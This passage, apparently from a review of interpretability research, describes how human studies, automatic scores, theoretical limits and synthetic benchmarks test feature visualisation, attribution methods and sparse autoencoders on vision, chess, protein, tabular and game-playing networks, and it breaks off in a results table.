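The 80% accuracy may overstate how well people understood the units, because the test photographs came from the two extremes of each unit's range. Someone who mistakes the pet unit from the earlier example for an animal unit will still pick a dog over a fire engine. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.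 It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy at the extremes did not necessarily stay easy, so a high score on the basic task is weak evidence that people can predict a unit's ordinary behaviour.

Another weakness of the basic task is that participants can use the weakly activating references alone to rule out one of the test photographs. If those references all show corn, for example, the test photograph with corn is probably the wrong one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with a control experiment. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which contain almost no information about what excites it. Participants should then have scored about 50%, but 62 people scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 46 people scored 53.6% on a vision transformer.

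In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer exceeded its new baseline by more. Subtracting the whole baseline may be too strict, since knowing what a unit ignores is arguably part of understanding it. Even so, small differences between networks on this task are not reliable.

### Pointing and describing

In the main part of their study, published in May 2026, Colin and colleagues used two tasks that did not involve ruling out a wrong photograph. They compared six vision transformers. Two of these, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained to classify labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of data for reuse in many tasks. All four were about the same size as ViT-B.

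The researchers tested the entries of sparse autoencoders instead of single units, to avoid polysemantic units. They trained one autoencoder on the final layer of each model, with 3,840 entries for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. For each model, they used the same 559 photographs and selected the three entries that contributed most to classifying each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different entries depending on the model.

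For each entry, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine top examples, and heat maps showing where the entry was active in those examples. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the entry to be active. In the other, they wrote a short description of the entry and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

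A click's score is the percentile rank of the activity at that point within the photograph, rescaled so that average activity scores 50. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel more active than 85% of the others scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100. A click on a pixel more active than only 35% scores 25, because 35 is halfway between 0 and 70. Without this rescaling, entries that are active in one small spot would have a different chance level from entries active over a wide area.

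The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the most active patches of the top examples, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same entry.

| Model | Learned from | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
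| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement.

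The click results depend somewhat on how the heat maps are made. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a different kind of heat map, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The instability of sparse autoencoders seems to matter less. Counting only the entries that reappeared in a second training run changed each model's click score by at most 3.3 points.

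More capable models did not have easier entries. Click score had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and −0.54 with accuracy at labelling the objects in a scene. Neither correlation is statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlation between plausibility and scene-labelling accuracy was −0.77, which is also not significant with so few models but would be a substantial trade-off if real.

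Models whose entries were active in small areas of the picture were more interpretable, with higher click scores (a correlation of 0.91) and more plausible descriptions (0.99). This is probably because a small active area gives people something definite to look at, whereas activity spread over half the picture could be a response to almost anything in it. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher on clicks than DINOv2.

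The other property that mattered was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. It correlated with click scores (0.84) and plausibility (0.85) on the main data set, but these correlations were weaker and not significant on a second one. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, made no significant difference, and neither did relying on the same parts of an image as people do. The correlations come from only six models, and the researchers tested many properties, so the findings need further testing before they can be treated as explanations.

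### Detecting a border artefact

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP, which splits a prediction's relevance among hidden units, helps people notice when a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. They trained two VGG-16 classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions for images with the border and had to say whether the border had influenced the prediction.

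The 125 participants were crowd workers, 25 for each of five methods, who were not required to know anything about AI. One group saw CRP maps with example images for the relevant units. The others saw ordinary attribution maps from LRP, SHAP, Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients. For three of the methods, the table shows how often people were right when the border had an influence (the true positive rate) and when it had none (the true negative rate).

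| Method | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP was significantly more accurate than all four alternatives. Participants with Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, yet they were the most confident, at about 77%, compared with 76% for CRP. They also rated their maps among the clearest. CRP received the lowest rating for clarity, so a study that measured only clarity would have ranked the most accurate method last. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that CRP gave people more to take in.

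However, the participants knew which artefact to look for. Someone checking a real classifier would have to find an unknown one, which is much harder. Even with CRP, people saw an influence in 27% of the cases where there was none. The study also doesn't show which part of CRP helped. The CRP group saw example images as well as heat maps, so examples chosen by activation might have worked as well as those chosen by relevance.

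### Automatic substitutes for human judges

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed replacing the participants with a computer. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a score that replaces them for the basic task.

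Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each trial, it gives the probability of choosing the right photograph:

$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,]\big)$

Here $q^+$ is the right photograph and $q^-$ the wrong one, $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating references, and $s$ is a photograph's average similarity to a set of references. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and $\alpha$ is a constant. If the right photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the wrong photograph has 0.4 to both, the expression in square brackets is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, so the right choice is more likely. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

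Across the units from the 2023 study, the correlation between this score and human accuracy was 0.80. The highest correlation any score could reach is about 0.82, because human accuracy on each unit was measured from only about 30 answers. The researchers then picked the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with the highest and lowest scores, and ran the experiment on them with 236 new participants. People did best on the highest-scoring units and worst on the lowest-scoring ones, and the correlation was 0.85.

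This is strong evidence that the score can replace people on the basic task. It also raises a doubt about the task, because DreamSim compares images without identifying what the unit responds to. If that is enough to predict how well people do, people may also be mostly matching pictures that look alike. The score also shares the task's problems with extreme test photographs and with answers reached by ruling out the wrong photograph.

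The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. This is better evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability than the correlations across six models are against it, because it covers many more networks. But it concerns single units, and dictionary entries might behave differently.

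Measures that don't imitate a human task have been less successful. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automatic measures of explanation quality with psychophysical experiments and found that the measures did not reflect what helped people.

In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reported a similar problem with sparse autoencoders for images. They adapted a test from language models, in which one model explains a dictionary entry and another has to predict its activity from the explanation:

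1. A captioning model describes every patch of an image in words.
2. A language model reads the captions and activations for five of the entry's ten top examples, and proposes a concept.
3. A language model receives that concept and the captions for the other five top examples and five random images, and predicts the entry's activation on every patch.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

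Chiaburu and colleagues validated this score in a user study. They then compared it with common measures of autoencoder quality, including how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds the activations, how few entries it uses at once and how similar its entries are to one another. These measures did not correlate with the new score or with each other. A dictionary that rebuilds a layer accurately from a few active entries may therefore still be hard for people to understand.

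## Tests with known answers and proofs of limits

Nobody knows in advance what the hidden units of an ordinary trained network respond to, so researchers can't check a method's results against known answers. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this problem for sparse autoencoders. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations.

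*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed how much such measures can miss. It compared autoencoders fully trained on language model activations with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The partly random versions scored about as well as the fully trained ones, though they should have done much worse. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automatic measure of interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting named concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits.

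The comparison is somewhat less damaging than it looks, because one version could still learn quite a lot. It let each dictionary entry move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more, where 1 means the same direction. An entry that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6. Even so, a good score on these measures is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own concepts.

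Researchers have found two ways to evaluate a method when they don't know what a network's units respond to. They can work out what the method could reveal about any unit, whatever it responds to, or they can build networks and data whose features they chose themselves.

### Do synthetic images take the same route as photographs?

Output units are an exception to the general ignorance, because each one stands for a known class. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used them to check synthetic images in an unmodified GoogLeNet. If an image synthesised for "cat" shows what the network looks for in photographs of cats, it should activate much the same hidden units on its way to the output as those photographs do. The check works as follows:

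1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and synthesise ten images for each, using the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. Run the synthetic images and photographs through the network and record the activations in every layer. Leave out photographs that the network misclassifies.
3. For each layer, calculate the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images. The pairs are two photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), two of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), or a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class ($r_{\text{syn}}$).
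4. Rescale the last of these:

$s = \dfrac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$

A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the average correlation is 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.32 between the synthetic image and photographs of its class, the score is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

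The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, which means that a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

Differences in the earliest layers may be harmless, since an image can have odd colours and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because those layers are supposed to detect complex patterns and parts of objects.

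Geirhos and colleagues repeated this check with two other sets of photographs as the baseline, to test whether any unfamiliar image would fail it. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for most networks, and NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs. Moderate unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, although synthetic images may be more unfamiliar than either set.

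The paper's evidence covers ten classes, one network and one method, which is too little to support its conclusion that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The check is also slightly biased against synthetic images. Two photographs of cats often also share a background, such as a sofa or a lawn, while a synthetic image is meant to leave out whatever the unit ignores, so even a perfect synthetic image might score below 1. But this bias can hardly explain scores near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects, since a synthetic cat's ears should activate the same units as real ears.

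Passing the check would not prove that an image accurately shows what a unit responds to, either. If a unit responds only to grass, a synthetic image of a realistic cow standing on grass would pass even though the unit ignores the cow.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its synthetic images almost at will while leaving its behaviour on photographs practically unchanged.

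### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The same paper examines whether a better search could make synthetic images reliable. It treats a unit as a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. It assumes the best case for the method, in which the search finds the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activation, $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$. The user then knows these two inputs and their activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$.

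The user can apply any rule $D$ to predict the activation for every other input from these four facts. A type of function counts as reliably understood only if some rule is guaranteed to work for every function of that type. The paper considers three standards: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it to within a set error, and predicting whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

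Someone who always guesses halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem shows that, for many types of function, no rule is guaranteed to do better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same type that has the same four facts and for which

$\max_x \lvert f'(x) - D(x) \rvert \ge \dfrac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$

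The proof needs only very simple functions. Suppose a unit has one input, and the search finds an activation of 0 at $x = 0$ and of 1 at $x = 1$. The unit might compute $\max(0,\, 2x - 1)$, which stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then rises to 1. Or it might compute $\min(1,\, 2x)$, which reaches 1 at 0.5 and stays there. At 0.5 the first function gives 0, its minimum, and the second gives 1, its maximum. Any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and no prediction can meet even the easiest standard for both.

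A tiny neural network can compute either function, so knowing that $f$ is part of a neural network doesn't help. The table summarises the results for the two easier standards. An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

| What the user knows about the unit | Activation to within a set error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
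| It is made up of affine pieces | No | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly | Yes |

Some of the negative results are weaker than others. For convex functions, no rule can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range, instead of half. For functions of a single input whose rate of change is at most $L$, the proof that no rule can meet the easiest standard applies only when $L$ is at least twice the average slope between the lowest and highest points. With a smaller $L$, the function can't deviate as far from a straight line.

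Even for affine functions of two inputs, knowing where the activation is lowest and highest, and its values there, does not determine the activation at other points. Both $0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1$ and $0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$ are lowest at (0, 1), with an activation of 0, and highest at (1, 0), with an activation of 1. At (1, 1), however, the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

This failure depends on limiting each component of the input separately. When the search instead limits the overall length of the input, the best input points in the same direction as the weights, as in the earlier example of a linear unit. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty on the input could make affine functions recoverable in this way. Units deep inside a network are rarely affine, so this is little help with them.

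### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems concern guarantees, so they don't imply that people always misread synthetic images. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, participants who saw only synthetic images predicted units' responses much better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that another unit could have the same synthetic images but respond differently, so the same guesses would fail, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. Whether training tends to produce units whose responses people can guess correctly is an open question.

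The two one-input functions above differ by more than half the range for every input between 0.25 and 0.75, so their disagreement isn't confined to a few unusual inputs. This weakens another objection to the theorems, which is that they require good predictions on every possible input, including static that no user would care about.

The argument also applies to top examples, because two functions can have the same ten highest peaks and behave quite differently elsewhere. Photographs pass the check on routes through the network by definition, but this limit still applies to them.

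If simple functions are easier to understand from their maximum, units that behave more like affine functions should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured human performance. They started each search from a photograph and measured how much the gradient turned between steps, since the gradient of an affine function never turns. People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search (a correlation of −0.36). But how far the whole search strayed from a straight line was almost uncorrelated with human performance (0.02), so Geirhos and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

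Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploration. They advise using it to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other evidence such as real images. This advice is a reasonable response to the theorems, because a hypothesis doesn't need a guarantee if someone later tests it.

Methods that keep synthetic images closer to photographs, such as MACO, could well do better on the empirical check, because those images should activate more of the units that photographs activate. A good score would be less informative for VITAL, because its search already optimises images to match the activations of real ones.

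To check how close their collection of images stays to natural ones, Zhou and colleagues ran a two-dimensional test in which they knew the "natural" distribution exactly. They measured how far their collection, and one containing everything above an activation threshold, were from that distribution on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At an average activation of 6, the distance was 0.31 for their collection and 0.42 for the threshold-based one.

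Being natural does not get round the theorems, because many functions can share the same most exciting photograph. But the formula for Zhou and colleagues' collection does offer a way out in principle. Rearranging it gives the activation in terms of an image's probability in the collection, $q(x)$, and among natural images, $p(x)$:

$a(x) = \dfrac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\dfrac{q(x)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}$

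In the earlier example with $\beta$ = 1, furry images were about 6.9 times as common in the collection as among natural images, and plain ones 0.34 times as common. The ratio of these factors is about 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3, the difference between the two activations. Someone who knew both distributions completely could therefore work out the activation on every natural image, up to a constant. Many different functions remain possible for a user who sees only a handful of images from the collection.

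### Relevance propagation on known equations

For attribution methods, the difficulty is to find a task in which the influence of each input is known. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in a fluid:

$\dfrac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dfrac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dfrac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$

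The system is chaotic, so small differences in its state can grow quickly. The state traces a butterfly shape with two lobes, circling one for a while before crossing to the other. The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers, of 128, 64 and 64 units, to take the current values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ and predict them 0.25 time units later. Its predictions accounted for 99.99% of the variation in the test data.

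Attribution methods measure different things, so one reference answer would not suit all of them. For the function $x^2$ at $x = 3$, the gradient is 6 and input times gradient is 18. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient between a starting value of 0 and $x = 3$, then multiplies by the change in $x$. This gives 9, which is how much the output rises between those two points.

Higgs and colleagues therefore calculated three references from the Lorenz equations, without using the network: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the state, and the gradient accumulated along a path from a baseline. They compared these with seven attribution methods at 500 points. Three of the methods were versions of LRP, which correspond to the second reference because the basic LRP rule is equivalent to input times gradient in this kind of network.

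Methods agreed with their own reference on the direction of an input's influence in 90–100% of cases, and with a reference meant for a different kind of method in 65–76%. The difference was much larger for the size of the influence, where the correlation was 0.86–0.99 with the matching reference, excluding one version of LRP, and 0.19–0.33 with a mismatched one.

The exception was the version that passes on only positive contributions in one of its layers, much like the z-plus rule. Its signed results correlated with input times gradient at 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the epsilon and gamma versions. Discarding negative contributions matters when the output is a quantity that some inputs raise and others lower.

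The network's explanations matched the equations best in the unstable region between the lobes, where its forecasts were worse, and least well on the lobes, where its forecasts were better. Higgs and colleagues suggest that small errors grow slowly on the lobes, so a network can forecast well there without having learned how each variable influences the others. Accurate forecasts are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the right relationships.

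A mismatch with the equations doesn't always count against the attribution method, because a faithful explanation of a network that has learned the wrong relationship will also disagree with them. The close matches are more informative, but the second reference uses the same formula as input times gradient, so the matches show that LRP agrees with this definition of a contribution, not that the definition is right. The study tested only the relevance of the three inputs, and did not examine whether the relevance of any hidden unit was correct or whether the hidden units had learned recognisable concepts.

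### Recovering planted features

Tests of concept discovery need known features inside a layer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the true quality of an autoencoder can be calculated only on synthetic models. Korznikov and colleagues built a test of this kind by generating the activations themselves:

1. Draw 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. These are the true features.
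2. For each sample, switch on about 20 features at random, give each a random strength and add them up.
3. Train an autoencoder with 3,200 entries, of which about 20 can be active at once, so that its settings match the data.
4. Compare each true feature with the entry that points in the most similar direction.

In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, more realistic version, the rarest feature appeared about three times in a million samples and the most common in about 6% of samples.

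| Type of autoencoder | Features recovered, equally common | Features recovered, unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries over a whole batch of samples | Almost none | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each entry | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka, which uses a nested dictionary | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the realistic version, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so the differences in their performance could not be seen from their reconstructions. When the features were equally common, BatchTopK accounted for about 67% of the variation, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had an entry with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit in top-k leaves less room for alternative solutions.

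When the features were unequal, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common ones. This fits the fish experiment by Beattie and colleagues, in which rarer body parts had worse entries. Sparse autoencoders are therefore least reliable for finding rare concepts, and failing to find one is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report more favourable results on a larger benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, in which they planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, so that a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 entries and scored each entry on how well its activity matched that of the most similar true feature. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels for the 4,096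 most common features averaged 0.974, so the data contained enough information for a higher score.

These results are compatible with the low recovery rates above. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over the dictionary's 4,096 entries rather than the 16,384 true features, and the entries can match at most a quarter of those features. Their features also overlap less, because 768 dimensions leave more room than 100. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a recovery percentage depends on how researchers match entries to features and applies only to the kind of data they generated.

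SynthSAEBench also shows why accurate reconstruction of the activations can be a misleading goal. Matching Pursuit, a type of autoencoder that picks its entries one at a time, had the most accurate reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but its matches got worse, evidently because it was exploiting chance overlaps between the features.

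All these features are straight directions by design, which is the case sparse autoencoders are meant for. Real networks may store some concepts along curves, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real network has or how strongly they overlap. They therefore regard the benchmark as a minimum test, meaning that a method that fails it is unlikely to work on a real network.

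Neither benchmark resembles an image, in which neighbouring patches often show the same thing. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, generated activations on a grid of 16 × 16 patches. Some of the planted concepts spread smoothly over many patches, and others covered only a small spot. An ordinary autoencoder treats each patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change its reconstruction score. The researchers added a part that predicts the smooth concepts at each patch from its neighbours, and a penalty for abrupt changes in those concepts between neighbours.

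They compared this spatial autoencoder with an ordinary one in 300 paired runs for each of four autoencoder types. The spatial version matched the true concepts better in every run for top-k and BatchTopK, in 98.7% of runs for JumpReLU and in 85.7% for the basic type. These percentages do not measure the share of concepts it recovered. The penalty itself raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points. The data suited the method, although the researchers deliberately did not generate them from the exact model it assumes.

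The spatial autoencoder also matched concepts better than the ordinary one on real activations from DINOv2. The researchers used the object labels in ADE20K in place of true concepts and, for each class, compared the F1 of the best dictionary entry with that of a classifier trained on the labels. The top-k entries reached 57.5% of the classifier's score with the ordinary autoencoder and 65.4% with the spatial one, though the spatial one reconstructed the activations less accurately.

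## Learned concepts in data that are not pictures

Concept discovery is easier with images because people can recognise a concept at a glance, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing, and large collections such as Broden and ADE20K supply labels. Researchers who study chess positions, proteins, patient records or people's choices have to find substitutes for these advantages.

### Labels from existing expertise

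In chess, researchers can use positions labelled by conventional chess software in place of labelled photographs. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether it had nevertheless learned human concepts in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They labelled positions from 100,000 human games using functions from the chess engine Stockfish 8, which has hand-written formulas for things such as threats, and 116 functions of their own. They then tried to predict each label from a weighted sum of one layer's activations, and repeated this for every layer and many stages of training.

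To check for false matches, McGrath and colleagues also predicted the labels from the raw board and from the network before training. Both predictions were poor for many concepts, but accuracy from the network's activations rose quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. It also rose over roughly the first half of the network's layers and then levelled off. Training had therefore made these concepts much easier to read from the activations. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that these results show correlation and not causation.

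In the 12 positions where the prediction of Stockfish's overall score erred most in White's favour, White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's activations may already have reflected this capture, which Stockfish's formula did not count.

For proteins, the labels come from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have annotated features such as binding sites. *InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a protein language model, which learns from sequences of amino acids, and compared the autoencoders' entries with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. The entries matched far more concepts than single units did. When the researchers randomised the model's weights, no entry matched a biological concept, but hundreds still matched individual types of amino acid. This control separates what the model learned from what is directly visible in its input, the amino acid sequence.

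Larger protein models had dictionary entries that matched more concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found matches for 48.9% of 476 concepts in a model with 3 billion weights, but for only 15–20% in one with 8 million. Entries that match no annotation still need a name. GPT-5 described all 16,384 entries in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), but in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, experts had to work out the meaning of individual entries by hand.

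Patient records are harder, because a table's columns have no natural neighbours. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, used diagnostic codes as concepts. They studied TabPFN, a network for tabular data, on four tasks from an emergency department, such as predicting whether a patient would die in hospital. The input had 64 columns, including age, vital signs and existing illnesses. For each unit and code they calculated two numbers:

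- Saliency is how much the unit's activation reveals about the code, from 0 (nothing) to 1.
- Selectivity is the saliency for that code divided by the unit's total saliency for all codes.

A unit with a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of two other codes has a selectivity of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for heart failure. With 22 other codes at 0.1 each, its selectivity falls to 0.3/2.5 = 0.12, so the measure depends heavily on how many codes are in the list.

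Knauer and colleagues shuffled the labels among patients to see what values would arise by chance, and corrected for the number of pairs they tested. Less than 1% of TabPFN's 4,608 units were significantly salient and selective. One of these, in a late layer, responded to diseases of the circulatory system. This test is much stricter than the overlap threshold in Network Dissection, so the low percentage doesn't show that tables produce fewer interpretable units than images do. But the evidence is also weaker than for chess or proteins, because there was no untrained network for comparison, some of the input columns already recorded related illnesses, and nobody changed a unit to see whether the predictions depended on it.

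### Teaching new chess concepts

People can't label examples of a concept they don't yet have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, therefore looked for concepts by comparing the many continuations of the game that AlphaZero explores before it moves. They searched for a concept direction that used few units and along which activations were consistently higher in the continuation AlphaZero selected than in weaker ones. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison.

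They first tested the approach on known strategic themes, using 100 puzzles for each. When they replaced a small part of a layer's activations with a vector along a theme's concept direction, AlphaZero chose a correct move more often on that theme's puzzles. At the best setting, the added vector was only 1% as long as the part it replaced, so the edit mostly shrank the activations. But it shrank them equally for every theme, and the improvement was largest for directions that had also done best on unseen positions, which is reasonable evidence that the directions affected AlphaZero's choices.

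Schut and colleagues then filtered the unlabelled concepts in two ways. They kept a concept only if training on examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to solve new examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not explain those concepts' directions better than human games did.

Finally, four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles for three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

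| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier. There was also no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so they might have learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts. The intervention on activations doesn't settle this either, since it tested only the known themes.

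Here grandmasters used their expertise to interpret example chess positions, whereas people can recognise what pictures show at a glance. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), notes that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and describes one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

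### Games with known objects and rules

In a computer game, researchers know what is on the screen and can change the rules. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to study networks that learn to play by trial and error. They first used LRP to pass the relevance of the output back to the last hidden layer, and kept the units that accounted for 90% of that relevance. They then used LRP to pass relevance from each of these units back to the input, and added it up over labelled objects, such as the ball or the paddle.

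In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in networks trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in networks trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN networks lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO networks played about as well as before. Changing the wall or the score display made no measurable difference to any of the networks.

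The second stage also works for inputs that aren't pictures. Beylier and colleagues compared the relevance of vision with that of joint angles and forces in a simulated arm that had to press buttons. The networks relied mainly on the arm's own signals when the buttons stayed in place. Networks trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more relevance.

These are real interventions, but they tested the importance of objects in the input, not the meaning of hidden units. The researchers didn't name the units individually. They summed the results for all the selected units, so opposite contributions through different units can cancel out, as in an ordinary LRP map.

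Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to naming what was inside the network. Their transformer played a game in which it had to sort objects into four buckets by a hidden rule. In one example, the rule sent either circles to bucket 0 and squares to bucket 2, or circles to bucket 1 and squares to bucket 0. The only feedback was whether each move was accepted. The network typically tried one rule first and switched to the other if the game rejected the move.

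The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and selected entries that were at least 80% precise for a concept, meaning the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions on which the entry was active. Recall is the share of decisions with the concept on which at least one selected entry was active. Group precision is the share of decisions with the concept among those on which any selected entry was active.

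| Concept | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the chosen object | 79% | 72% |
| Chosen bucket | 100% | 51% |

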